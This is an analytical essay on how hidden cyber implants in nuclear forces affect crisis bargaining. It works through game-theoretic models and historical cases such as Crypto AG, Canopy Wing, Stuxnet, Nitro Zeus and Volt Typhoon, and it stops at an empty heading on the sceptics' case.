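If winning is worth 1, giving in costs nothing and disaster costs 20, the greatest acceptable risk is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

If everyone knew who had more resolve, there would be no crises in this model, because the less resolute side would know it was going to lose and would give in before running any risk. Powell finds that crises arise only when there is real doubt about who will hold out longer, so that each side may expect the other to back down. An implant seems to create this situation, because the attacker knows it has less to fear from a nuclear war than the target supposes, while the target still expects the attacker to be frightened.

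### How much suspicion makes the target yield

Consider the last moment of a crisis, when each side has to stand firm or back down. Suppose an attacker with an implant always stands firm, and an attacker without one does so 2% of the time. If the target puts the chance of an implant at $h$, it should put the chance that the attacker will stand firm at

$$q = h + 0.02\,(1-h)$$

With the payoffs above, the target should stand firm if $q$ is below 1 in 21. It should yield if $h$ is above about 2.8%.

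That low threshold is a problem for the thesis. A target that suspects even a 1 in 30 chance of an implant should back down, and there will be no war. So the danger depends on targets that greatly underestimate the chance that they have one.

Suppose that 10% of rivals of a certain kind have an implant, but the target thinks only 1% do. It stands firm, believing that the chance of a collision is about 3%, when it is actually 11.8%. If the target had known the right figure, it would have yielded. With these payoffs, a target with accurate beliefs would never accept more than a 4.8% chance of collision.

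The threshold depends heavily on what the target would lose by giving in. If it would lose 4 instead of nothing, because its government might fall, the greatest risk it will accept rises to 5 in 21, and it should stand firm until it puts the chance of an implant above about 22%. Powell expects a small nuclear state to run more risk to keep its government in power than the United States would run to remove it. A government in that position could seriously suspect an implant and still refuse to back down. Underestimating the chance of an implant is therefore essential to the argument when the target has an acceptable way out, but less so when it has none.

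The calculation also assumes that an attacker with an implant always stands firm. If the target is certain to stand firm too, the attacker should do so only if it prefers fighting to giving in. Suppose that, compared with giving in, fighting a disarmed target is worth 1 to the attacker and fighting after the implant has failed is worth −20. The attacker should then fight only if the implant has at least a 20 in 21 chance of working, or about 95%. Few attackers could reasonably be that confident in an implant they have never fully tested on the real system. The rest would stand firm only if they thought the target might back down or if they were overconfident in the implant.

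### Do targets underestimate their exposure?

Gartzke and Lindsay expect that states with implants in their forces will "typically underestimate their vulnerability". This is bound to be true in one sense, because a state that sensibly puts the chance of an implant at 10% underestimates it whenever an implant is there. But 10% is more than enough to make the target yield in the example above, so the thesis holds only if many targets put the chance close to zero.

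They expect such false confidence for two reasons. The attacker tries to leave no evidence, so a target that judges by what it sees will find nothing wrong. Nuclear powers are also used to thinking that their weapons deter an enemy no matter what it knows about them. *The Standstill Conundrum (2021)* likewise says that nuclear states "have long taken for granted" their second-strike forces.

Gartzke and Lindsay concede, however, that nuclear powers will gradually realise that someone may have compromised their forces, whether or not anyone has. They accept that this fear may make states more careful, which would reduce the risk of war. They still think the affected states will be too confident, but they offer no data to support this judgement.

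Fearon argues that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement about who would win is a sign that one of them knows something the other doesn't. A sceptic could reply that a government should therefore distrust its own estimate, especially when its rival acts more boldly than it would if that estimate were right. In the earlier bargaining example, the target would need to put the chance of an implant at only 1 in 9 to offer the attacker the 0.75 it wants.

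A crisis also gives the target time to learn. Suppose the target initially puts the chance of an implant at 1%, and an attacker without one would take each escalating step only half the time. After two such steps, the target should put the chance at about 3.9%, which is above the threshold of 2.8%. If it started at 0.1%, it would need to see five steps. If it started at zero, no number of steps would change its estimate.

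One problem with this reply is that leaders can think of many explanations for a rival's boldness other than an implant, such as domestic politics or a bluff. Another is that a target that gave way whenever it felt suspicious would encourage rivals without implants to act as though they had them, so it has a reason to resist some demands even when it has doubts about its missiles.

Targets can also overestimate the threat. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that fear of cyber operations could create use-or-lose pressure regardless of how well the operations would work, and that a state might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. Exaggerated suspicion may therefore not lead to the quiet retreat that the simple model predicts.

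Whether a target is too confident probably varies from state to state. Gartzke and Lindsay expect targets with complex systems and skilled defenders to be more likely to notice a breach. They worry most about pairs like the United States and North Korea, where the stronger state can place an implant and the much weaker one may be poor at finding it.

### A hidden implant compared with an open missile defence

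An implant that stops missiles from launching protects the attacker much as a missile defence does. Powell models a defence of effectiveness $e$ as reducing the expected loss from disaster from $d$ to $(1-e)d$. If winning is worth 1 and disaster means a loss of 20, a 50% effective defence raises its owner's resolve from 4.8% to 9.1%, and a 90% effective one to 33%. An implant therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to make the attacker willing to press a crisis further.

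Powell wrote about the American missile defence that President George W. Bush ordered in 2002, which everyone knew about. He finds that such a defence makes the United States more likely to intervene against a small nuclear state, and makes that state more likely to back down. Both effects are small unless the defence is very good. As the defence improves, the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States rises at first, because it becomes less clear which side is more resolute. The risk falls below its original level only when the defence is almost flawless and the small state can see that it is bound to lose. The risk can rise even if nobody overestimates the defence, because the United States accepts more risk in exchange for a better chance of getting its way.

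A hidden implant should be riskier than an open defence. The attacker presses harder, but the target doesn't know that anything has changed, so it has no reason to back down sooner. Even a nearly perfect implant would not make it obvious who should give in, as a nearly perfect open defence would. This goes beyond Powell's model, which has no secret defences, but it follows from his explanation of why nearly perfect defences lower the risk.

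His model also suggests a limit to the danger. He compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk and both sides bear the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the first side quits. States in his examples quit early. In one, a state that would accept a 10% risk to be sure of winning runs a risk of only about 1.5%, since holding out longer doesn't guarantee victory. If the target quits at 1.5%, it makes little difference that the attacker would have gone on to 30%. The most dangerous target would be both unaware of the implant and unusually determined. Gartzke and Lindsay imagine such a target, a weak state that goes to the brink because it wrongly believes its weapons will make the stronger side give way.

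All these results depend on the crisis being a contest of nerve. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises (2019)* treats brinkmanship as one of four models, each suited to different circumstances. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power (2015)*, standard accounts of brinkmanship give the balance of military strength almost no role, largely by assumption. An implant changes both that balance and how bad a disaster would be, so a threshold such as 2.8% is better read as an illustration of how suspicion affects the target than as a forecast.

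### Games with implants on one side or both

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* adds cyber weapons to the game of Chicken. It starts from the usual table of payoffs and adds uncertainty about whether one or both players have a "left-of-launch" capability, meaning a way to stop missiles before they take off. American officials have discussed using such tools in addition to missile interceptors. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the tools would give decision-makers more options, according to an article for the Arms Control Association.

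The effect of secrecy is easiest to see when one side moves first. Suppose North Korea decides whether to challenge the United States over some issue, and the United States then decides whether to concede or fight.

- If the United States has no left-of-launch capability, it would rather concede than risk a nuclear strike. North Korea knows this and makes the challenge, and the United States concedes.
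- If it has a reliable capability that North Korea knows about and can't remove, it would rather fight. North Korea knows this too, so it makes no challenge.
- If it has a reliable capability that North Korea doesn't know about, it would rather fight, but North Korea still expects it to concede. North Korea makes the challenge and gets a war.

In the third case, neither side wanted war when the dispute began. North Korea would not have made the challenge if it had known about the capability, and the United States would have preferred no challenge.

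Braden Soper (2019), in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game*, works out the equilibria of a similar game, in which players can attack each other's nuclear command systems before a war. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. He solves one version where the players know each other's abilities and two where neither is sure of the other's.

He finds that when only one player has strong cyber capabilities and both know it, the imbalance is stabilising, because the stronger player has the resolve to stand firm. When the players are unsure of each other's capabilities, the same imbalance can be stabilising or destabilising, depending on their prior beliefs. This matches the role of $h$ in the simpler model, where a target above the threshold yields and one below it stands firm. The finding also weakens any general claim that hidden implants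 cause war, since the outcome depends on beliefs that outsiders can rarely observe.

The stabilising case with full knowledge may be rare in practice, because it applies mainly to implants that the target can't remove in time.

Soper finds that conflict is more likely when both players have strong cyber capabilities, whatever they know about each other. Fearon's discussion of first-strike advantages suggests why. He imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can promise not to. Suppose each side could disable the other's forces, so that whichever strikes first has a 95% chance of winning at a cost of 0.2. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.75 to hold back. They can't both get that much, so no peaceful split is safe, even if neither side has secrets.

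Fearon doubts that wars often start in quite this way. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the range of acceptable deals and so make other problems worse. Similarly, two rivals might live for years with implants in each other's forces, which could then become dangerous in a crisis that began for some other reason.

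### Allies on either side

A nuclear power often promises to protect its allies with its weapons. Those allies have to rely on its assessment of its own missiles, which may be wrong. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that an ally of the target might provoke the attacker in ways it would avoid if it knew that the weapons protecting it were compromised. The models above start with two nuclear powers already in a dispute, but a bold ally can make such disputes more frequent, and the target may then back that ally with weapons that don't work.

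The implant makes risks seem acceptable to the attacker, but they look reckless to an ally that depends on the attacker for protection and doesn't know about the implant. Gartzke and Lindsay think this could cause discord in the alliance and give the ally a reason to protect itself. The attacker could reassure the ally by telling it about the implant, but each additional government that knows the secret makes a leak more likely.

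Both kinds of ally could be involved in a crisis over Korea, although Gartzke and Lindsay don't work through the example. If South Korea's leaders didn't know about an implant in the North's nuclear missiles, they might see the United States refuse to back down and conclude that it was risking South Korean cities. Even if they did know, they would still have to worry about conventional artillery, which the implant wouldn't stop, so the risk might look much worse to them than to Washington.

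## What changes when the target finds or suspects an implant

A target might find an implant before the attacker uses it, or think it has found one when none exists. Gartzke and Lindsay distinguish six cases by whether the target's forces contain an implant, whether the target detects anything, and whether it can mitigate (remove or work around) what it detects. For each case, they give the outcome they expect in a crisis between nuclear powers. The table below follows the manuscript they submitted to the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in August 2016, not the article published the next year.

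| | No implant | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Deterrence | War |
| Target detects something but can't mitigate it | Bluff, or use-or-lose | Coercion, or use-or-lose |
| Target detects something and mitigates it | Spiral | Spiral |

Monitoring errors can lead a target to believe it has found an implant that doesn't exist. A rival may also plant misleading evidence of one to frighten it.

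### The six outcomes

If there is no implant and the target finds nothing, both sides judge the missiles correctly and deterrence works as usual. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this where the target's defences are good enough to discourage a rival from trying to plant one, perhaps between the United States and Russia. They are less optimistic even about that pair because of Canopy Wing, the American programme against Soviet command systems.

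If the target misses an implant, the two sides disagree about how a war would go, and the risk of war rises. An attacker is most tempted to plant one in a small arsenal, because it has a better chance of disabling the whole arsenal. The stronger state wants the implant in case deterrence fails, but having it makes that failure more likely.

A target that finds the implant and can't remove it in time has good reason to settle. The attacker can now use the implant to coerce, but it has to hurry. Gartzke and Lindsay advise backing up the demand with other visible threats, such as mobilised forces, before the target recovers. The settlement may not last. In the earlier bargaining example, the attacker would hold out for at least 0.75 of the stake while the target's missiles were disabled. Once the target had repaired them, it would again offer no more than 0.7, so it would have a reason to repudiate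 the deal.

A rival with no implant can win the same concession if the target wrongly believes there is one. This is the bluff in the table. The rival may have planted the evidence, or it may be exploiting a fault in the target's monitoring.

Either discovery could also make the target more aggressive. A target that would rather gamble than accept a loss may fire its missiles or escalate in some other way while it thinks some of the missiles still work. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this use-or-lose pressure to be especially intense when the target has found only part of the damage and is counting on weapons that no longer work. The attacker may then fear that the target is about to strike, and decide to attack first while its implant still works.

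If the target removes the implant, the two sides agree again about what its missiles can do. But the target has learned that its rival was preparing to disarm it, which makes this crisis and later ones harder to settle. The same happens if the target mistakes something harmless for an implant and removes it, because it draws the same conclusion about its rival. Gartzke and Lindsay call both outcomes a spiral. In their table they assume that mitigation works, although they point out that an attacker may have several ways in. A target that removes one implant and misses another is back in the cell marked "war", and may be more confident than before it looked.

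### Why they think an undetected implant is worse

Most writers on the subject worry more about use-or-lose pressure. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a typical article from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that leaders who fear they have lost their second strike may be tempted to use their nuclear weapons pre-emptively, and that the mere existence of cyberattacks could create enough doubt to cause this.

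Gartzke and Lindsay find this plausible, but they think bad news about the balance of power could just as well persuade the target to compromise. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the target would lose 100 if the rival struck first, and 90 if the target did, because the rival would hit back with most of its weapons. The target then gains by striking first only if it thinks there is more than a 90% chance that the rival is about to attack. If striking first would cut the loss to 50, the threshold falls to 50%, which is still a lot to infer from finding hostile code.

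The calculation covers only an all-out strike. Acton thinks a state afraid of being disarmed would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to terrify its opponent into backing down. It might also issue nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later. These steps require much less certainty that an attack is coming.

North Korea is a difficult case for the claim that discovery is safer. Its 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if the state judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is approaching. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that even a slight sign that its command system was vulnerable would be enough to make a state like this strike first. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that everything depends on how people react to risk and uncertainty, and their ranking is a judgement about those reactions.

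The effect may also depend on what the target finds. A target that discovers a fault in one type of missile can still rely on its other weapons and its sensors. But if it discovers that someone has altered its warning data, its operators may stop trusting any information they receive. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation, partly because even a small change could spread distrust through a system whose algorithms the operators don't fully understand.

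### The pairs of states most at risk

Strong states are better both at planting implants and at finding them. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore expect deterrence to hold best between two strong states, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think it is slightly weaker between India and Pakistan, whose defences have gaps that tempt an attacker but whose hackers may not be good enough to exploit them. (They consider a crisis between those two dangerous for other reasons, including the very short time their leaders would have to decide.)

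The most dangerous pairs of rivals, in their view, are unequal ones like the United States and North Korea, because the stronger side will almost certainly install an implant as a precaution. Their other example is Israel and Iran, although Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The United States and China are also a dangerous pair, but China has a reasonable chance of finding an American implant, which makes coercion, use-or-lose pressure and spirals more likely. China might also break into American command systems to look around. The United States would probably notice, and would be alarmed because it couldn't easily tell whether the intruder had come to spy or to sabotage.

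This ranking rests on general reasoning, and part of it is out of date. In 2016, Gartzke and Lindsay wrote that North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile the following year, and a larger and more varied arsenal is harder to disable completely.

### Spying and preparing to attack

Spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart because both begin with someone breaking into a network, learning how it works and keeping a way back in. When the purpose is a later attack, the American military calls this "operational preparation of the environment". Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, ask what would happen if the United States or China discovered such an intrusion during a crisis. They note that a state can develop and test a missile mostly at home, but it has to do much of the preparation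 for a serious cyberattack inside its rival's networks. The rival is most likely to find the intrusion during a crisis, when it steps up its defences.

The target would have some clues about the intruder's purpose. Someone who breaks into the controls of a power station is more likely to be preparing sabotage than gathering intelligence. A burst of messages between the intruder and its code may mean the intruder is about to act, and a poorly hidden intrusion may mean it planned to act soon. But routine spying can produce the same messages, and an attack can come without them. An intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout started out as spies.

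The intruder can't easily reassure the target. If it explained which networks it had entered and why, the target could throw it out. A promise only to spy would do little to reassure the target, because the intruder could use the same access to wipe important files. Acton adds that even if the target proved that the code could only copy data, the intruder could send something more harmful through the same security hole until the target found and closed it.

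Buchanan and Cunningham relate this to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. A state may break into a rival's command network only to watch for signs of a nuclear launch, which Acton regards as a strong defensive motive. The target sees an intruder in the system it would need for retaliation. If it assumes the worst and puts its forces on alert, the intruder may take the alert as a sign of a launch.

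American officials have interpreted intrusions as part of a cyber war before. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers penetrated unclassified American networks in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze, and the United States hacked back into Russian computers to find out more. Richard Clarke, a White House security official, called the Russian activity "cyberwar reconnaissance", and John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, told Congress in a classified briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Buchanan and Cunningham, however, treat the episode as intelligence collection.

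Spying on a command system can also help an attacker directly, for instance by revealing where mobile missiles are. A state can rarely tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but when it finds an intruder in its command network, it knows that at least some of its defences have failed. Acton thinks this discovery could make the state fear an imminent attack even if it were certain the intruder had only collected information.

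### How governments might respond

Buchanan and Cunningham consider four ways a government might respond to discovering an intrusion during a crisis. It might use force because the intrusion seriously threatens it, or because it already had political or military reasons to escalate and would otherwise have tolerated the intrusion. It might hold back because it thinks the cyberattack wouldn't do much harm, or because it expects serious harm but has stronger reasons to avoid a war.

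The threat might seem serious enough for a government to use force for several reasons. Removing an intruder thoroughly takes time, which leaders don't have in a crisis. The rival's other actions may have already made it look hostile. Leaders may be angry, which tends to make people more willing to take risks, whereas fear tends to make them more cautious. The technicians who regard such intrusions as routine may not take part in the decision. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), which reports on a four-year project by American and Chinese researchers, similarly warns that specialists in cyber operations and nuclear forces rarely work together. The project concluded that the two countries could reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

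The United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham relied on official documents, statements and military writings. They found the risk of a rival mistaking spying for preparation to attack acknowledged in American policy. In Chinese writings, they found acknowledgement of how hard it was to tell preparation from attack, but no discussion of how this could lead to escalation. The two countries also had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that the risk could not be dismissed, but acknowledged that others could use the same evidence to argue that the technology creates no such risk.

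Surveys, simulations and studies of past incidents have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. Americans surveyed were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Joshua Rovner, drawing on his work with Tyler Moore, argued that states can use cyber capabilities openly with little blowback. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (2017), Buchanan rejected that argument as Rovner had presented it.

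Much of this research may not apply to a nuclear crisis. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, object that the studies behind one optimistic policy brief were not designed to show whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, suggest that both sides could be right. In ordinary times, cyber operations give leaders a less threatening alternative to conventional weapons, but in an acute crisis they create more opportunities for misperception and mistakes. If so, a long record of mild responses to hacking is poor evidence of how a government would react to finding an implant in its missile controls during such a crisis.

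### Alarm without an attack

A target can end up in the left-hand column of the table even if nobody tries to bluff it. A state could mistake spying for sabotage, and Acton describes two other ways a cyber operation could mislead it into thinking that its rival was attacking its nuclear forces.

- Malware meant for ordinary military networks could spread into nuclear ones. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which makes it hard to keep the two sets of networks apart.
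- The state could blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Clarke said that officials assumed Iraq was responsible. Investigators eventually traced the intrusion, now known as Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear systems, so in a crisis with one of them the United States might blame it for an intrusion by another.

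A false alarm doesn't require an intrusion. If a state doubts its ability to detect a sophisticated cyberattack, finding nothing won't reassure it much. It might blame sabotage for an ordinary breakdown, and Acton notes that its operators may be tempted to agree if they would otherwise be held responsible. When a radar wrongly reports incoming missiles, the mistake becomes clear once they fail to arrive, but no such event would reveal that an implant was imaginary, so the target could go on believing in it throughout the crisis.

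A state's response depends on what it fears. China or Russia might think that the United States was trying to disarm it. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but it might see interference with its early-warning system as an attempt to weaken its missile defences before a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly mentioned the option of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on the nuclear command system.

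Suspicion can also lead a state to take risks in peacetime. If it fears losing contact with its forces, it may predelegate, giving lower commanders or machines advance authority to retaliate. It may also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, because a hacker might use them to block an authorised launch. These measures make it harder for an implant to stop retaliation but easier for someone to launch by mistake or without permission. A commander with predelegated authority might, for example, mistake a local communications failure for the start of a war.

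### What an inspection can tell the target

A worried target can inspect its forces. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they contain a disabling implant, and that the inspection catches 90% of implants but raises a false alarm in 5% of clean systems. For 1,000 targets like this, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No implant | 45 | 855 | 900 |
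| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of an implant is 90 in 135, or about 67%. After a clean result, it is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

In the earlier crisis example, the target should back down if it puts the chance of an implant above about 2.8%. An alarm raises that chance far above this threshold. Even if nineteen out of twenty implants that set off the alarm were spying tools, the chance of sabotage would still be about 3.3%. The target therefore has little reason to stay calm just because it can't easily tell spying from sabotage.

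A clean inspection result can be dangerous too. Before the inspection, a target that correctly put the chance of an implant at 10% would have backed down. After a clean result, it puts the chance at 1.2% and stands firm, which is the right decision given the odds. But ten of the 865 reassured targets have an implant, and they face attackers that won't back down. About 17 more face rivals that have not planted an implant but stand firm anyway. The inspection raises the number of crises in which neither side backs down from zero to about 27 in 1,000.

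The same inspection makes an overconfident target safer. If all 1,000 targets had put the chance of an implant at 1%, they would all have stood firm without an inspection, and neither side would have backed down in 118 crises. An alarm raises such a target's estimate to about 15%. If all 135 targets with alarms then back down, the number of such crises falls to 27.

Some of those 135 might strike instead because of use-or-lose pressure. If every confrontation in which neither side backs down ends in war, more than two-thirds of the 135 would have to strike for the inspection to cause more wars than it prevented. If only half of those confrontations end in war, about a third would be enough. The example therefore supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that an undetected implant is worse only when the target starts out too confident and few targets respond to an alarm by striking.

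With the same rate of false alarms, an inspection that catches slightly more than three-quarters of implants is enough to reassure the target, because a clean result brings the estimated chance of an implant below 2.8%. But the target may overrate the inspection. It can measure the detection rate only on implants it knows about, and a skilled rival will design implants to pass the checks it expects. If the inspection catches only half of that rival's implants, the real chance of an implant after a clean result is about 5.5%. The target should then back down, but it still believes the figure is 1.2% and stands firm. Repeating the inspection won't help if it misses the same implant every time, so the target would do better to try a different method.

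## Known cases of compromise planted in advance

Governments have secretly compromised each other's equipment for decades, and a few of these operations are now public. The evidence for them is uneven. Some appear in official documents, court orders or the findings of a parliamentary inquiry, while others rest only on press reports citing unnamed officials or on papers from a single spy service. An accusation without published proof, such as China's about Nvidia's chips, is weaker evidence than any of these.

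### The rigged cipher machines of Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which governments used to scramble diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They rigged many of the machines so that their own codebreakers could unscramble the messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

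Some customers became suspicious. During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina came to believe that Britain was reading its messages. A company representative flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the machines. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who apparently knew nothing about the scheme, and held him for nine months. After Bühler's release drew publicity, several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts. Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately, according to the CIA's internal history of the operation.

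The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on that history in February 2020. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. The evidence is therefore very good, but a spy agency's account of its own success may exaggerate how easily it fooled people.

The machines leaked messages but disabled nothing, so they couldn't have stopped anyone from retaliating. They provide some evidence on whether targets underestimate their exposure, a weak point in Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. Iran was suspicious enough to jail a salesman and still kept using his company's product. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, which fits the expectation that false confidence is a bigger problem for weaker states, which often have to buy such equipment from abroad.

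### Canopy Wing and the Soviet reaction

Canopy Wing, the reported American programme against Soviet command links, is the only one of these cases aimed directly at a superpower's nuclear command. East German intelligence obtained the documents on it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Besides blocked communications and simulated voices, Gartzke and Lindsay list microscopic carbon fibres to short-circuit equipment, precision weapons to destroy command bunkers, and jamming through the transmitters of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America.

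The published list for Canopy Wing is mostly electronic warfare and bombing. It mentions no code or device already inside Soviet equipment, so Canopy Wing may not have involved an implant. Canopy Wing still resembles an implant because it depended on weaknesses the Soviets could fix once they knew about them. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the United States would have had only one chance to use it, in a massive first strike.

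The United States never launched such a strike. The Soviet response to the programme is less certain. According to Lindsay's later account, the Soviets changed their communications protocols, but Green and Long say only that they "may have" fixed the weaknesses in their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The evidence that the programme existed also comes from the East German side, which makes this one of the weakest cases.

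If the Soviets did quietly fix the weaknesses, the danger may have remained. In the earlier bargaining example, the attacker demanded at least 0.75 of the stake because of its implant, and the target offered no more than 0.7. If the target secretly removes the implant and the attacker doesn't notice, neither figure changes and they still can't agree, though the attacker's estimate is now the wrong one. The repair protects the target's missiles, but it prevents war only if the attacker learns of it.

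*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes Project RYaN, a joint effort by Soviet and East German intelligence between 1981 and 1989 to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, almost all the officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing for such a strike. They took the poor protection of American missile silos as evidence, because missiles that couldn't survive an attack seemed useful only for striking first.

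Soviet military exercises reflected the same fear. Long's *A cyber SIOP?* describes a 1984 Soviet exercise in which American bombers took advantage of heavy jamming to hit key command centres, and an attack on the Soviet nuclear forces followed at once. The Soviets were so alarmed in general that it is hard to tell how much the Canopy Wing papers added to their fear. They also seem to have overestimated the threat, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about targets underestimating it.

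Green and Long's main historical case is the secret American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. As the tracking improved, the Soviets began to keep these submarines in "bastions", waters near home where their own ships and aircraft could protect them. Holmes points out that longer-range missiles made this possible, and that the Soviets had long preferred defence anyway. A target with enough time and money could rearrange its forces in response to a weakness in its second strike, but could not have done so in a crisis lasting a week.

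### Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus

Stuxnet, the best-known case of planted sabotage, damaged Iran's centrifuges by changing their speed. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. The security firm Symantec later identified an earlier version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. The operation therefore went unrecognized for more than two and a half years after a defender had a sample of its code.

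Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that software had damaged some centrifuges. Iran replaced machines, improved its defences and kept enriching uranium. It also built up its own hacking forces. The United States later indicted seven Iranians for attacks on American banks from 2011 to 2013. Many analysts regard those attacks as partly a response to Stuxnet, though sanctions are another plausible motive.

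There is excellent evidence of what Stuxnet did, because anyone with the right skills can examine its code. The weaker evidence about who made it comes mainly from unnamed officials who described a joint American and Israeli operation to the New York Times. Neither government has formally acknowledged it. Stuxnet destroyed machines at a uranium enrichment plant, so it took no existing weapon away from Iran.

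Nitro Zeus was closer to the kind of implant that Gartzke and Lindsay have in mind. According to a New York Times report of February 2016 and the documentary *Zero Days*, it was an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if a war broke out over its nuclear programme. To prepare, the military had reportedly placed implants in Iranian networks. It shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of 2015 and never used it. These accounts rely on people involved in the planning, most of them unnamed, and little public evidence shows what Iran found or removed.

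If they are right, the two sides negotiated that agreement while Iran's defences were secretly compromised. This is evidence against the claim that hidden implants usually prevent agreement, but it is limited because Iran already knew that the United States was far stronger. Implants that raised the attacker's estimated chance of winning from, say, 0.9 to 0.95 would have created a much smaller disagreement than implants that raised it from 0.5 to 0.95. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the implants couldn't have given the United States false confidence that it was safe from nuclear retaliation.

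### North Korea's failed launches

In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Many later launches failed, including most of those of the medium-range Musudan missile. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) describes the operations as targeting the missiles' command, control, telemetry and guidance systems before or during a test.

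Nobody outside the governments involved can tell how many of the failures were sabotage. New missiles often fail because of bad welds, poor parts or rushed testing, and the Musudan had been tested little. In 2016, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the Americans were responsible. The next year, North Korea successfully tested missiles with a different engine, including its first intercontinental missile. It might have changed the design to escape sabotage or because the old one was bad.

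Valeriano and Jensen think the operations demonstrated American capability while avoiding escalation, although they failed to stop the programme. The claim about capability is doubtful, because if North Korea couldn't distinguish sabotage from bad engineering, it would have learned little from the failures about what the United States could do. President Donald Trump was more worried about escalation. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, he told his homeland security adviser that cyber operations were "going to get me in a war".

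Spoiling a test also differs from disabling a missile that is ready for war. Long quotes a proposal by John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, to plant flaws in North Korea's warhead designs so that any warheads that reached their targets would be duds. Harvey said North Korea's leaders would then no longer "own" their nuclear weapons. That would be almost exactly the situation Gartzke and Lindsay describe, but there is no public evidence that anyone has carried out the proposal.

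### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American and allied agencies attribute to the Chinese state. Microsoft and the agencies exposed the group in May 2023, after finding it in American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases. In February 2024 the American agencies said the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, perhaps to slow an American military response to an invasion of Taiwan.

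The group rarely leaves malicious code on the networks it enters. It mostly uses stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from the staff's. It has access but has not yet installed code to cause harm, so a defender who finds it has no such code to inspect for what an attack would do. The group did put malicious code on hundreds of home and small-office routers to disguise where its traffic came from. The FBI removed that code in December 2023 with a court's permission.

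These court filings and agency findings document the intrusions well. The purpose of the intrusions is inferred largely from the fact that many of the networks had little intelligence value. China denies involvement and calls the story American disinformation. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a meeting the previous year, Chinese officials had made indirect remarks that most of the American delegation took as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

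If the Americans understood those remarks correctly, China used an exposed compromise as a threat. The cyber commitment problem suggests that this should be difficult, since the target can remove any compromise it learns about. But infrastructure belongs to thousands of companies and towns, and a government that finds intruders in some of their systems can't easily be sure about the rest. The threat could therefore remain after exposure, as it could with an implant that is too hard to remove in time. The same approach might not work against a nuclear command system, which has fewer owners and is better guarded.

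Officials and outside experts disagree about how much access remains. In July 2025, an official at the National Security Agency said that the campaign had failed to maintain its hidden access. That November, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government and military had also been probing his country's infrastructure, and named Volt Typhoon among the groups involved. As of 2026, public evidence does not show that the United States has found every intrusion. It has responded with public warnings, repairs and the court-approved operation, and is not known to have used military force.

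### The sceptics' case

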